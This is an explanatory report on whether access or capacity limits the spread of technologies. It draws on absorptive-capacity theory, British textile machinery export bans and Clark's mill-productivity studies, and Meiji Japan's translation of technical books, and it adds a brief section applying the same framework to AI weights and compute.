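# Access and Capacity as Bottlenecks in the Spread of Powerful Technologies

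## Access, capacity and how to tell which one is the bottleneck

The diffusion of a technology is its spread from its first developers to other actors, such as rival firms, other states and occasionally armed groups. This spread is rarely even. Some actors have a new technology working within a few years, others get it decades late, and many never do. The diffusion gap is the distance between the leader and a later actor, measured in years of delay or as a difference in performance at one moment. Two obstacles account for much of this gap. An actor may be unable to obtain the technology, or may obtain it but be unable to make it work.

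Access is the ability to obtain a technology's artefacts, materials, designs or services, whether by purchase, permission, gift or theft. Export bans, secrecy and high prices all reduce it. Capacity is the skills, organisation and knowledge that an actor needs to make a technology work, reproduce it or improve it. Capacity includes organisation because skilled individuals are often not enough. In his adoption-capacity theory of military innovation, Michael Horowitz gives organisational change as much weight as cost. Jeffrey Ding, in his work on technologies such as electricity, focuses on how widely an economy can adopt them.

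In the nineteenth century, the English inventor Henry Bessemer sold rights to his patented process for making steel cheaply. The buyers had the design and the legal right to use it, which is about as much access as anyone can have, but they lacked the capacity to make it work, and they sued. Bessemer knew how to run the process but had failed to convey that knowledge to them, and in the end he set up a steel company instead.

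An actor can stand in any of four positions:

| | Has capacity | Lacks capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Has access** | Bessemer's own company, which held the process and knew how to run it | Bessemer's customers, who held the same process and could not |
| **Lacks access** | A chipmaker with experienced engineers to whom foreign suppliers may not sell their best machines | A state that wants a nuclear weapon and has neither uranium nor physicists |

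Which bottleneck an actor faces matters to anyone who wants to speed or slow the spread of a technology. Supply-side controls, which restrict the export or sharing of materials, equipment or knowledge, mainly limit access. They can badly hurt the chipmaker, but they would have achieved almost nothing against actors like Bessemer's customers, who already had the goods and were still failing to make them work.

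### Using, copying and advancing

How much access and capacity an actor needs depends on its goal, and capacity matters more as the goal moves from using a technology to building it to improving on it. An airline that flies a jet needs the aircraft, parts, and people who can fly and maintain it. A manufacturer that wants to build the same jet needs drawings, alloys, machine tools, and a workforce that can make parts to the tolerances in the drawings. A manufacturer that wants to build a better jet than anyone else's still needs materials and tools, but it has to develop the design itself because no such design exists yet for it to buy.

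Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, build a formal growth model on a similar distinction between adopting techniques from the world frontier and inventing new ones at it. They also cite earlier work on how a country may do well by imitation and then stall because large incumbent firms can use their power to block the switch to innovation. Success at copying is therefore weak evidence that a country can innovate. "This country has the technology" could mean any of three things, and this ambiguity often confuses arguments about who is ahead.

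### What capacity consists of

*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) is the standard account of how firms learn from outside. Cohen and Levinthal define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize useful outside knowledge, take it in, and put it to commercial use. Their central claim, drawn from psychology, is that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who learned the programming language LISP after Pascal did much better than students who started with LISP, partly because the Pascal students already grasped the concepts behind the commands.

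A firm's capacity, however, is more than the sum of its employees' abilities. It may rely on a few "gatekeepers" who follow outside research and translate it for colleagues, but the colleagues still need enough background to understand the translation. Cohen and Levinthal argued that hiring experts, paying consultants or acquiring another company helps only somewhat when the new knowledge has to fit with the firm's other activities, because using it depends partly on knowing the firm's routines, which people learn only by working there. They cited earlier findings that new technical staff took considerable time to fit in.

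Lockout can occur when a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field. The firm loses the knowledge it would need to judge new developments, so it may not notice when the field becomes valuable. If it does notice, it has more to learn than before, which makes investing less attractive. The firm may never return to the field, even if each of its decisions is rational.

Cohen and Levinthal tested part of this on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, with data from 1975 to 1977. If firms do research partly to be able to learn, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful and hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal reasoned that basic science is harder to absorb than applied science because nobody has tailored it to a firm's needs. Their results fit the prediction. Research spending rose with the relevance of basic science to an industry (a coefficient of 0.189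 in one specification) and fell slightly with that of applied science (−0.080). In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even spent more on research where rivals' findings leaked more freely, although this result fell just short of significance under one of the three estimation methods. The evidence is indirect, because the data didn't measure how hard the learning was, and a firm can spend on research without absorbing outside knowledge. Still, the leakage result is some evidence against the view that published or leaked knowledge is free to use, because firms would then have had good reason to spend less on research where more leaked.

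Codified knowledge is know-how recorded in manuals, drawings, papers or code. Tacit knowledge is harder to pick up because it is hard to write down, so people learn it by practice or from someone who has it. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Michael Polanyi and Technology* (Beira, 2026) describes him as a co-owner of several patents with long experience of industrial research. His examples in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) were cloth and steel, industries that had plenty of written procedure but where efficiency and quality still depended on "a measure of unspecifiable know-how".

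Scientists can struggle to reproduce a result even when the methods are published. For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group in Moscow measured the quality factor of sapphire crystals (roughly, how long a crystal keeps vibrating after a disturbance). Western laboratories had great difficulty reproducing the results and grew suspicious of them. Trust returned only when Russian and Western scientists made the measurements together in the same room.

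Makers can build capacity into a product by making tacit knowledge explicit. When the Japanese company Matsushita was developing a home bread-making machine in 1985, its engineers could not mechanise kneading, which takes a baker years to master. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, became an apprentice to a hotel's head baker and eventually noticed that the baker twisted the dough while stretching it. After a year of prototypes, the machine could do the same, and anyone who bought one could make decent bread with no skill. Buyers then needed only access to the machine to use it, but a rival who wanted to manufacture it still needed the capacity to do so.

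### The advantage of coming late

The argument so far is that latecomers learn less because they know less. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued nearly the opposite about countries. Marx had written that the more developed country shows the less developed one its future. Gerschenkron called this a half-truth, because a country's backwardness could lead it to develop along quite different lines, and often faster. It could borrow tested technology, and the advanced countries could supply it with capital goods, skilled labour and technical assistance.

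Such a country could often find substitutes for what it lacked. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, describes Gerschenkron's scheme, in which England industrialised largely through the market, Germany made up for scarce capital with large banks, and Russia, further behind, relied on the state. The further behind a country started, the more it depended on borrowed technology and the more it favoured large plants and capital-intensive methods. In this report's terms, a latecomer with access to foreign machinery could use institutions such as banks or the state to make up for some of its missing capacity. Fishlow also notes a weakness in the theory. Gerschenkron based it mostly on countries that caught up, and the many that did not have since become more prominent. The theory can therefore explain how a latecomer catches up, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

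Acemoglu and colleagues put both ideas into one equation. Let $q$ be a country's level of technology divided by the frontier's, so that 0.5 means halfway there. The improvement the country gets from one unit of effort at adoption is

$$B = \theta \cdot q^{-\varepsilon}$$

where $\theta$ is absorptive capacity and $\varepsilon$, a positive number, sets how strongly backwardness helps. Gerschenkron is in the second term, since a smaller $q$ leaves more to borrow. Cohen and Levinthal are in the first. The two multiply, so distance from the frontier is worth little to a country that can absorb little. Take $\varepsilon = 1$. A country at a quarter of the frontier level gets $4\theta$ from each unit of effort, and a country at half the frontier level gets $2\theta$. If the poorer country has only half the absorptive capacity of the richer one, its advantage is gone.

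In the long run every country in this model grows as fast as the frontier, because one that fell ever further behind would find borrowing ever easier. Countries differ in where they settle:

$$q^* = \left(\frac{\theta \beta \pi}{\Gamma(\rho + g)}\right)^{1/\varepsilon}$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from a new product, $\beta$ the chance that the firm gets to keep it, $\Gamma$ the cost of adoption, $\rho$ how heavily people discount the future and $g$ the growth rate of the frontier. With $\varepsilon = 1$, halving absorptive capacity halves a country's long-run position. With $\varepsilon = 2$, it lowers that position by about 29 per cent. Total lockout cannot happen in this model, because $\theta$ is fixed and does not decay when a country neglects a field. The main disagreement between the two traditions is probably whether capacity decays, and how fast. The answer may differ between a firm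 in a fast-moving industry and a whole economy.

How many years a country is behind the frontier depends on the gap in level and how fast the frontier grows. A country at half the frontier level is about 35 years behind if the frontier grows at 2 per cent a year, but one year behind if the frontier doubles every year.

The size of a diffusion gap isn't enough to tell whether access or capacity caused it. In the formula for $q^*$, doubling the cost of adoption has the same effect as halving absorptive capacity. Acemoglu and colleagues also define $\theta$ broadly enough to include barriers to adoption as well as science and training. A country that cannot find a seller could therefore end up at the same $q^*$ as one that cannot find engineers.

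### The bottleneck test

The bottleneck is the factor that would raise an actor's capability most if it were relaxed while the others stayed fixed. Finding it therefore requires relaxing either access or capacity, holding the other fixed, and seeing whether capability rises.

Suppose a factory has ten machines and four trained crews. Each machine needs one crew to run and makes 100 units of cloth a week when it does. Only four machines can run, so the factory makes 400 units a week. Four more crews would double output to 800, but ten more machines would not change it. Capacity is therefore the bottleneck until the factory has as many crews as machines, when access to machines becomes the bottleneck.

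In practice, each factor can usually substitute a little for the other. Crews can practise on spare machines and strip them for parts, and a very good crew can run more than one machine. A simple way to allow for this is to replace the smaller of the two numbers with their harmonic mean, which makes output $100 \times 2MC/(M+C)$ for $M$ machines and $C$ crews.

| Machines | Crews | Output if the scarcer factor sets the limit | Output if the factors partly substitute |
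|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 400 | 571 |
| 20 | 4 | 400 | 667 |
| 10 | 8 | 800 | 889 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Doubling the machines now raises output by 17 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for doubling the crews. Capacity is still the bottleneck, but extra machines help too. With four crews, output can never pass 800, however many machines the factory buys.

The size of the increase in each input matters. In the partly substitutable case, adding one crew raises output from 571 to 667, and so does adding ten machines. If training a crew costs more than buying ten machines, it makes sense to buy the machines, even though crews are the scarcer factor. An actor that keeps buying equipment it can't fully use may therefore still understand its own problem.

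The historical evidence comes from events, such as a ban lapsing, a spy delivering a set of drawings or an experienced engineer emigrating, rather than from neat doublings of access or capacity. If capability rises soon after access opens up, access was probably the bottleneck; if nothing happens, capacity probably was. But capacity takes years to build, so a short period of observation will make it look like the bottleneck more often than it should. Events also tend to come in bundles. When a supplier ships a machine along with the fitters to install it, access and capacity change at once, and we can't separate their effects by looking at what follows.

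### Where the line blurs

Money, more than any other factor, makes it hard to tell access from capacity, because it buys equipment, which is access, and also pays for training and salaries, which build capacity. Acemoglu and colleagues show that richer countries sent more telegrams per head in 1900, had more telephone lines in 1950 and used the internet more in 2000. None of these technologies was secret. Poor countries may have been unable to afford the equipment, or they may have lacked the people and institutions to run it, and the correlations are consistent with both explanations.

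Hired experts raise a similar problem. A foreign engineer who runs a plant under contract supplies a service, so by the definition above the plant's owner has access to skill. If the engineer trains local staff, some of that skill becomes the owner's own capacity. A collapse in output when the contract ends shows that the owner had only access.

A translated manual can count as either access or capacity. It is access because someone can hand it over, sell it or steal it. But a state that employs people able to translate and interpret foreign manuals has a form of absorptive capacity, and the translation is its product. A workable rule is to count as access whatever can arrive in finished form, and as capacity whatever the recipient still has to learn. Patents require finer distinctions. As Polanyi observed in a passage that Beira quotes, a patent discloses an invention to the public but grants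 a monopoly on its use. Everyone gets access to the design, but only licensees get permission to use it, and neither group necessarily gets the know-how, as Bessemer's customers discovered.

Willingness also matters. An actor with access and capacity may decide against building something because of the expense, the law, its allies or its conscience. Several states with reactors and first-rate engineers have never made a nuclear weapon. The absence of a technology is therefore poor evidence of an obstacle, and the bottleneck test is informative only for actors that were trying to build it. Willingness depends partly on access and capacity. A government finds a project less attractive if it expects to fail, and in a case of lockout a firm declines to invest because it no longer knows enough to see the point, so its lack of capacity looks like a choice from outside.

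### The same terms applied to AI

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's outputs fit the data and feedback it receives. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute, concentrated in one project, while running it for a single user takes far less. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. Some developers keep their weights private and charge customers to use the model over the internet, which lets them cut a customer off. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time, and models soon lose that status as better ones appear.

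Chips, weights and paid services are matters of access, while having people who can plan a large training run and work out why it is going wrong is a matter of capacity. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, uses the term "deployment parameters" for the conditions that bear on who will develop advanced AI. Its list can be divided in much the same way, with the size, productivity and location of the research community under capacity, and key inputs and the supply chain under access.

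Copying an AI model can mean two things. The first is duplicating the file of weights, which is trivial and gives a thief or a downloader access to the model and the ability to use it. The second, which is the sense that applied to the jet, is training an equivalent model, and the weights do not contain instructions for that. An open-weight release therefore comes close to a clean test of whether access or capacity is the bottleneck for use, because everybody gains access to the weights on the same day while the downloaders' chips and engineers stay the same.

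## British textile machinery and its spread, 1780–1914

In the late eighteenth century, British inventors and factory owners mechanised cotton spinning, and later weaving. A spinning machine draws out cotton fibres and twists them into yarn on rows of spindles, and a power loom weaves the yarn into cloth. Britain's first modern spinning factory opened in 1771. For about seventy years afterwards, British governments tried to keep the machines and the people who could build and run them in the country. Modern chip export controls have a similar aim.

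### The bans on machines and workers

Parliament introduced the bans piecemeal. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists eight statutes on textiles alone between 1695 and 1786. Acts of 1785 and 1786 covered the metal trades, and the 1786 act also banned the export of equipment for making paper, glass, pottery and leather. It was an offence to entice skilled workers abroad, and in 1799 Parliament extended this rule to coal miners.

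The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, did much to coordinate enforcement, and customs officers seized machinery at the ports. People were harder to stop than machinery. Samuel Mearbeck, who had reached Boston with a set of cutlery tools, wrote home in 1817 that customs officers there had asked how he got out of England without taking a false oath. He replied with a line from a satirical poem saying that whoever imposes an oath is the one who makes it, and the officers laughed and wrote it down.

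By 1825 about two thousand British artisans had moved to the Continent, according to Clark (1987), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, and machines and methods had spread with them. France had a modern spinning mill by 1778, the Ruhr by 1784, the United States and Prussia by 1791, Russia by 1793 and Switzerland by 1794. One mill is far from an industry, but in 1833, with the machinery ban still in force, several leading cotton manufacturers from Alsace toured English factories and reported seeing nothing of particular interest. They thought themselves behind only in the finest yarns, though they may have been boasting. The bans must at least have made machines slower and more expensive to get, but nobody can say how much faster the machines would have spread without them.

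Parliament lifted the restrictions in two steps. In January 1824 the economist J. R. McCulloch argued against them in the *Edinburgh Review*, and a parliamentary committee took evidence on them that year. Parliament then let artisans leave but kept the ban on exporting machinery, though exporters could apply to the Board of Trade for exceptions. A mechanic could now legally move to Belgium and build machines there that were still banned from export. Jeremy concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the ingenuity of the officials who ran it. Another committee examined the policy in 1841, and an act of 1843 ended it.

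### Machines for sale to almost anyone

Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, had firms that specialised in building textile machines. One of them, Platt, exported at least half of its output in 1845–70. *Technology in the Great Divergence* (Clark and Feenstra, 2003) describes what foreign customers could buy from such firms: technical information, the machines themselves, help with building the mill, managers, and skilled operatives to train the local workforce. Customers could also take machines on trial. By 1913 the six largest makers employed more than 30,000 people.

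Platt's order books show how far the machines travelled. The table gives orders for ring frames, a type of spinning machine, in nine sampled years from each period. One order usually covered several machines.

| Country | Orders, 1890–1914 | Orders, 1915–34 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 131 | 23 |
| England | 110 | 74 |
| Brazil | 95 | 43 |
| Spain | 95 | 35 |
| Mexico | 75 | 7 |
| Italy | 69 | 29 |
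| India | 66 | 132 |
| Japan | 66 | 117 |
| China | 5 | 64 |

England placed only about 12 per cent of orders in the earlier period. That understates Platt's home market, because the figures leave out another machine, the mule, which English spinners still used heavily. Still, the full list of buyers covers more than twenty countries, including Peru, Guatemala and Nicaragua.

Distance was no longer much of an obstacle for any place with a good port. In 1906, sending a ton of cotton goods thirty miles by rail from Manchester to Liverpool cost 8 shillings, and shipping it 7,250 miles from Liverpool to Bombay cost 30 shillings. In the 1840s an Indian firm that had trouble with a British machine waited at least ten months for the maker's reply, but from 1865 a telegram could reach Britain within a day.

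Mills still cost more in some countries than in others. By Clark's figures for about 1910, a complete mill cost 38 per cent more per spindle in India than in England, 63 per cent more in Russia and 93 per cent more in Japan. The buyer's own government often caused much of the difference. Russia, for example, charged a tariff of about 45 per cent of the value of English machinery.

Mills abroad could also hire British experts. In 1895, 27 of Bombay's 55 mill managers were British, and so were 77 of the 190 engineers and masters who ran the departments under them. The first Indian mills got even the stones under their machines from Britain.

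### How much work one operative did

Machines, managers and raw cotton were available almost everywhere, so cheap labour should have drawn the industry out of Britain. A Chinese mill worker cost about 11 per cent of what an English one did, and labour made up about 62 per cent of the English cost of turning cotton into cloth. Clark calculated that if every country used labour, coal and capital in English proportions, a Chinese mill should have produced cloth at 53 per cent of the English cost and earned 22 per cent a year on its capital, against 8 per cent in England. At those rates, a million dollars invested for twenty years would have grown to $54 million in Shanghai and less than $5 million in Lancashire.

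In 1911 Britain still had 40 per cent of the world's factory cotton spindles and 81 per cent of net exports of cotton yarn and cloth. Outside Asia, low-wage producers generally needed tariffs to hold even their home markets.

Clark's explanation was that each worker in low-wage countries did much less work. He counted the machines each worker tended, treating one loom as equal to about 91 ring spindles because they took about the same labour in a British mill. A New England worker tended 2.97 of these "loom-equivalents" per shift, an English worker 2.04, a German 1.28 and an Indian 0.50. Clark's best-known result is that one New England worker tended as many loom-equivalents as 1.5 workers in Britain, 2.3 in Germany, or almost 6 in Greece, Japan, India or China. This comparison does not measure how much cloth they produced.

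Correcting wages for the number of workers needed explains most of the puzzle. An English worker earned $5.00 a week and an Indian worker $0.78, but an Indian mill needed about four people to do the work of one English worker, so the same work cost about $3.18 in wages. After this correction, only China and India had lower total costs than England, and Japan's were about level. These were also the only low-wage countries that competed with Britain in open markets.

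The obvious objection is that employers put more people on each machine because people were cheap. That makes sense only if the extra people save something else, usually by getting more out of the machine, and in 1910 machines in low-wage countries generally produced no more per hour than British ones. Clark nevertheless calculated how much the objection could explain if it were partly right. Let $u$ be the gain in output per machine, $z$ the ratio of interest on machinery to wages in Britain, and $w_B/w$ the British wage divided by the local one. The most extra workers an employer could justify for each British worker is then

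$$u\left(1 + z\,\frac{w_B}{w}\right)$$

Clark set $u$ at 0.15, a gain that Japanese and Chinese mills may have achieved by the 1920s, and $z$ at 0.23. For China this gives $0.15 \times (1 + 0.23 \times 5.00/0.54) = 0.47$. Chinese mills actually used 3.25 extra workers, so cheap labour would explain about a seventh of the excess.

Two other explanations for the overstaffing also fit the evidence poorly. Cheap cotton breaks more often and needs more workers to repair it, but mills in low-wage countries were just as overstaffed in doffing (taking full spools off the machine), which breakages do not affect. Inexperience should also have hurt the American South, whose industry grew by 9.4 per cent a year and recruited hill farmers who had never seen a factory. Yet its workers tended 2.65 loom-equivalents each, compared with 0.48 in China, where the industry grew about as fast.

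### Railways and the gap between rich and poor countries

Clark and Feenstra made a similar argument about whole economies. Differences in income per head were modest around 1800, but by 1910 the average American had 9.4 times the income of the average Indian. They argued that a shortage of capital was an unlikely cause, because investors could and did move money abroad. Across nineteen countries, returns on government bonds had no significant relationship to income. Indian railway bonds, which the Indian government guaranteed, returned 3.65 per cent, while American railway bonds returned 6.03 per cent.

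If capital is free to move, it goes where it is productive, and this magnifies any difference in efficiency. Let $y$ be a country's income per head relative to India's, $A$ its relative efficiency (the output it gets from given amounts of labour, capital and land) and $\alpha$ the share of income that goes to capital. Leaving land aside,

$$y = A^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha$ at one third, a country four times as efficient as India will be $4^{1.5} = 8$ times as rich. Clark and Feenstra, who allow for land, estimate that Britain was 4.4 times as efficient as India and 8 times as rich.

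A country can be inefficient because it has old technology or because it uses new technology badly. To tell these apart, Clark and Feenstra studied railways, where the equipment was much the same everywhere. They valued freight and passenger traffic at common prices and divided the total by the number of workers. Around 1914, output per worker was $1,743 in the United States, $898 in Britain and $297 in India. Indian railways had access to both equipment and expertise, yet their output per worker was a third of Britain's. They imported most of their equipment from Britain, and in 1910 they employed about 16,000 Europeans and people of mixed descent, who held almost all the skilled and supervisory posts.

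The evidence for overall efficiency, which takes track and equipment into account, is less clear. India's railways scored 28 per cent of the American level, but Sweden's scored only 35 per cent and Australia's 41 per cent, both below Japan's 46 per cent, though Sweden and Australia were much richer than Japan. India, Sweden and Australia all carried little traffic per mile of track. This probably accounts for some of India's low score, and it is weak evidence of how well anyone ran the trains.

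Still, there is a strong case that access was not the main obstacle in the late nineteenth century, at least for machinery. Buyers in poor countries had the same mills and railways as buyers in rich ones, and often the same foreign managers, but their results differed greatly. This suggests that capacity was the obstacle, but it doesn't show exactly what was missing.

### Culture, management or food

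Clark blamed "local culture" rather than the workers themselves. Around 1910, Poles, Portuguese, Greeks and Italians made up 27.8 per cent of the workforce in the cotton mills of the northern United States, which had the most productive operatives in the world. Mills in their home countries needed three to six times as many workers per machine. Emigrants may have been unusually energetic, but Clark thought the selection would have to be implausibly strong to explain the difference, and Portuguese workers who went to Brazil showed no such improvement.

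Clark also had reports of workers who could have tended more machines and refused. Arno Pearse, who toured Indian mills in the 1920s, watched two spinning frames in Bombay for three minutes without seeing a broken thread, yet the workers would not take on any more. They told him that they were content with their wages and that it would be unfair to do more when so many others wanted work. In a city full of unemployed people, this sounds as much like bargaining as like culture. Clark replied that such disputes broke out everywhere, but that in India they were over whether a weaver should tend two looms instead of one, and in Britain six instead of four. He argued that bargaining alone could not explain why the disputed number was higher where wages were higher. He admitted, though, that his sources gave him no explanation more specific than "local influences". In effect, he attributed to culture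 whatever remained after he had ruled out the alternatives, so his argument depends on how well he ruled them out.

Wilkins (1987), in *Efficiency and Management*, thought that Clark had dismissed management too soon by treating the presence of British managers as proof that management was adequate. Wilkins pointed to the trouble British companies had exporting management, and to Japanese textile companies such as Naigaiwata, which operated mills in China. A manager hired from Lancashire brings personal skill but not the organisation that made the skill effective at home. Cohen and Levinthal made a similar argument about firms that hire experts. Clark defended his position in *Can Management Develop the World?* (1988).

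Hanson (1988), in *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, took what he called the "traditional view" and relied on Daniel Buchanan's 1934 study of Indian industry. Buchanan had not settled how much of the overstaffing came from inefficient labour and how much from employers making sensible use of cheap labour. For jute, a coarse fibre used for sacks, he estimated that Indian mills used only 1.33 workers for every British worker, after correcting for shifts. If that is right, Indian workers could be nearly as productive as British ones in an industry similar to cotton. Clark (1989), in his reply to Hanson, also titled *Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?*, disputed the jute evidence. British mills still processed 186,000 tons of jute a year in the late 1920s, compared with 217,000 in the late 1890s, which is hard to explain if Indian mills had workers who were nearly as good at a fraction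 of the wage. He also cited a British weaving shed where thirteen experienced weavers, each running three looms, achieved between 70 and 93 per cent of the possible output. Workers clearly can affect output, but the differences among these weavers were small compared with a gap of four to one.

Gupta's *Work and Efficiency in Cotton Mills* offers two further explanations for India. Workers may have been too badly fed and housed to work harder, or managers may have failed to see that they would gain by paying more and asking for more work. Clark knew about the poor nutrition. Adult men in Indian factories weighed 105 pounds on average, compared with 132 for British artisans a generation earlier. But he thought mill work needed dexterity more than strength, and that employers could have fed their workers cheaply if food had been the problem. Gupta's second suggestion would explain why they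 didn't.

Later developments in Japan are hard to reconcile with a cultural explanation. Clark's figures for 1910 put Japanese and Indian operatives at about the same level. Clark and Feenstra track subsequent output per worker in both industries, with the 1905–09 level set at 100 in each country.

| Period | Bombay | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1905–09 | 100 | 100 |
| 1915–19 | 99 | 135 |
| 1925–29 | 91 | 180 |
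| 1935–39 | 106 | 281 |

Both industries bought their machinery from England. Changes in mill management can nearly triple output per worker in thirty years, but a national culture seems unlikely to change enough in that time to do the same. Braguinsky and Hounshell, in *History and Nanoeconomics in Strategy and Industry Evolution Research*, likewise argue that superior human and organisational capabilities helped Japan's leading spinning firms overcome deep structural obstacles. The table cannot show whether Japanese managers organised the work better or Japanese workers were readier to accept heavier loads. Probably both were true, and each made the other easier.

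### Technical books in Meiji Japan

Clark and Feenstra dealt with machines and the people who came with them, not with knowledge in books. A Japanese entrepreneur could order a spinning frame from Platt long before he could read about one in Japanese. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that this lack of technical knowledge in Japanese was a serious obstacle, and that the Meiji government (1868–1912) removed it.

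They counted technical books in 33 languages using the catalogues of national and other large libraries. They included books on industry, technology, applied science, commerce and agriculture, but not pure science or medicine. In 1870, 84 per cent of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Japanese had similarly few, but Japan's national library has 706 technical books in Japanese published by the end of 1880 and 2,823 published by the end of 1890. The 1890 figure is higher than the 1870 total for any European language except English and French.

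Translation was slow at first because Japanese lacked the technical terms. A feudal lord obtained an English book on cotton spinning, but his adviser Ishikawa Masatatsu, who read Dutch but not English, had to wait a year for a Dutch translation. Japan's first cotton spinning mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the lord hired Ishikawa. Translators also needed to agree on terms, because a reader could understand little from three books that each used a different word for the same part.

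The government started this work before the Meiji period. After American warships arrived in 1853, it set up an Institute of Barbarian Books, which published an English–Japanese dictionary in 1862. The first printing was only 200 copies, but a much larger one followed in 1866, and a dictionary with two to three times as many words appeared in 1871. Translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated Japanese already knew. The word for telegraph, *denshin*, combines "electric" and "message". About 100 new words entered Japanese each year before the 1860s, about 500 after 1866, and more than 1,000 after the 1871 dictionary.

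Translators put only eight Western technical works into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but by 1900 the total was 608. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the translators they could identify for 1870–85 were government employees. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, because a rival could paraphrase one and sell it.

Japan's exports shifted towards manufactures soon afterwards. Manufactures made up about a quarter of exports from 1868 to 1883, with no upward trend, although the country had opened to trade in 1858. By 1896 their share had risen to about 60 per cent, and it stayed near that level for decades.

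### Testing whether the books mattered

Much else was changing in Japan in the 1880s, so the timing alone is weak evidence. Juhász and colleagues therefore compared industries. If a lack of written knowledge was the obstacle, gaining that knowledge should have helped most in industries where British inventions were most useful, such as spinning, and hardly at all in industries such as charcoal-making.

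To measure what each industry had to gain, they compared two sets of texts. One was the official summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. The other was 460 English-language technical manuals, mostly from the middle of the nineteenth century, which they sorted by industry. They turned each set into a list of numbers that records how often each word or pair of words occurs, with less weight for words that are common everywhere. The "British Patent Relevance" of industry $i$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

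$$\text{BPR}_i = \frac{\sum_j p_j\, m_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j m_{ij}^2}}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of word $j$ in the patents and $m_{ij}$ its weight in the industry's manuals. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

Suppose the only words were "spindle", "engine" and "hearth", with weights of 3, 4 and 0 in the patents. A spinning manual with weights of 4, 3 and 0 would score $24/25 = 0.96$, and a charcoal manual with weights of 0, 3 and 4 would score $12/25 = 0.48$. Real vocabularies are much larger, so real scores are much lower. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, while lead, spices and charcoal scored about 0.01 or less. The scores don't use Japanese texts, which matters because the Japanese government may have chosen to translate books for industries that were going to do well anyway.

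Industries with higher scores did grow faster in Japan. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with export growth 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, and with productivity growth 1.2 points a year faster. Over twenty-five years, an extra 1.2 points a year makes an industry about 35 per cent more productive than it would otherwise have been. The export result is firmer, because Juhász and colleagues had no direct data on productivity and used a model to infer it from trade flows for 56 industries. The scores also explain only about 11 per cent of the variation in export growth across 71 Japanese industries, so much else affected export growth.

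Juhász and colleagues' case for causation depends mostly on two comparisons, the first of which is with other countries. Outside Japan, industries with higher scores tended to grow more slowly, by 3 points a year on average, and other Asian countries did not show the Japanese pattern. The effect was 7.8 points higher in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian than in other regions, but because it was minus 7.0 points in those other regions, the net effect was less than one point. Countries with plenty of technical books avoided falling behind in the new industries, which fits the theory, but their growth came nowhere near Japan's. Juhász and colleagues reply that Japan started later and so had more to learn.

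The second comparison is between Japan before and after the books appeared. From 1875 to 1880, exports grew more slowly in high-scoring industries, as they did in other poor countries. The relationship turned positive around 1890 and was clearly positive by 1895, 37 years after Japan opened to trade. This is evidence against explanations based on something permanent, such as geography or an old tradition of literacy. The main result also holds when Juhász and colleagues use later British patents or American ones, drop textiles, look only at manufacturing, or allow for how much steam power each industry used.

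Timing does less to rule out the government's other policies. Juhász and colleagues point out that most reforms were in place by 1875, but schools and colleges take a decade or more to show results. Compulsory schooling began in 1872, and between 1874 and 1890 enrolment rose from 40 to 91 per cent of boys and from 15 to 72 per cent of girls. Children who started school in the 1870s were entering the mills in the 1880s, when the books were reaching libraries. The government also founded an engineering college in 1871 and hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers, who supplied about 9,500 person-years of work. The industries with the most to gain from British manuals probably also had the most to gain from workers and engineers who could understand them.

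### Full output from the machine, little from the worker

Japan's success seems to conflict with Clark's figures, which still put its operatives among the least productive in the world in 1910. The two fit together once output per worker is split into output per machine and machines per worker. These are Clark's figures for about 1910:

| | England | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarn per spindle per hour (ounces) | 0.651 | 0.628 | 0.515 |
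| Cloth per loom per hour (yards) | 6.07 | 5.96 | 4.01 |
| Loom-equivalents per worker | 2.04 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Hours run per year | 2,775 | 6,526 | 5,302 |
| Weekly wage | $5.00 | $0.80 | $0.54 |

A Japanese spindle produced 96 per cent as much per hour as an English one, and a Japanese loom 98 per cent. A spindle turns at the speed its owner sets and produces close to its rated output as long as someone keeps it supplied and mends the broken threads, whether that person tends 200 spindles or 600. But Japanese workers each tended about 26 per cent as many machines as English workers, so output per worker was about a quarter of the English level (0.97 × 0.26).

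A Japanese mill used much more labour per yard than an English one, but its wages were only 16 per cent of the English level, so its labour cost per yard was still about a third lower. It also ran its machines more than twice as many hours, so each expensive imported spindle produced over twice as much yarn in a year. Chinese mills paid even lower wages, but they got only 79 per cent of English output from a spindle and 66 per cent from a loom. The Japanese had therefore learned to run the machines well by 1910, and they learned to run them with few people over the following decades.

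### Did translation remove an access barrier or a capacity barrier?

Juhász and colleagues describe translation as making technology easier to access. This is right for a mill owner who could not read the existing technical knowledge until he could buy a translation in a shop, since his own abilities need not have changed.

For Japan as a whole, the bottleneck looks more like capacity than access. Until the 1850s access was a barrier because the government banned most foreign books on pain of death, but after the country opened, anyone with money could import an English manual. Few could read it, and Japanese had no words for much of what was in it. The dictionaries and the corps of translators were a national form of absorptive capacity, which the state used to give access to firms that had none of their own. This large central investment meant that thousands of firms did not each have to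 build the same capacity.

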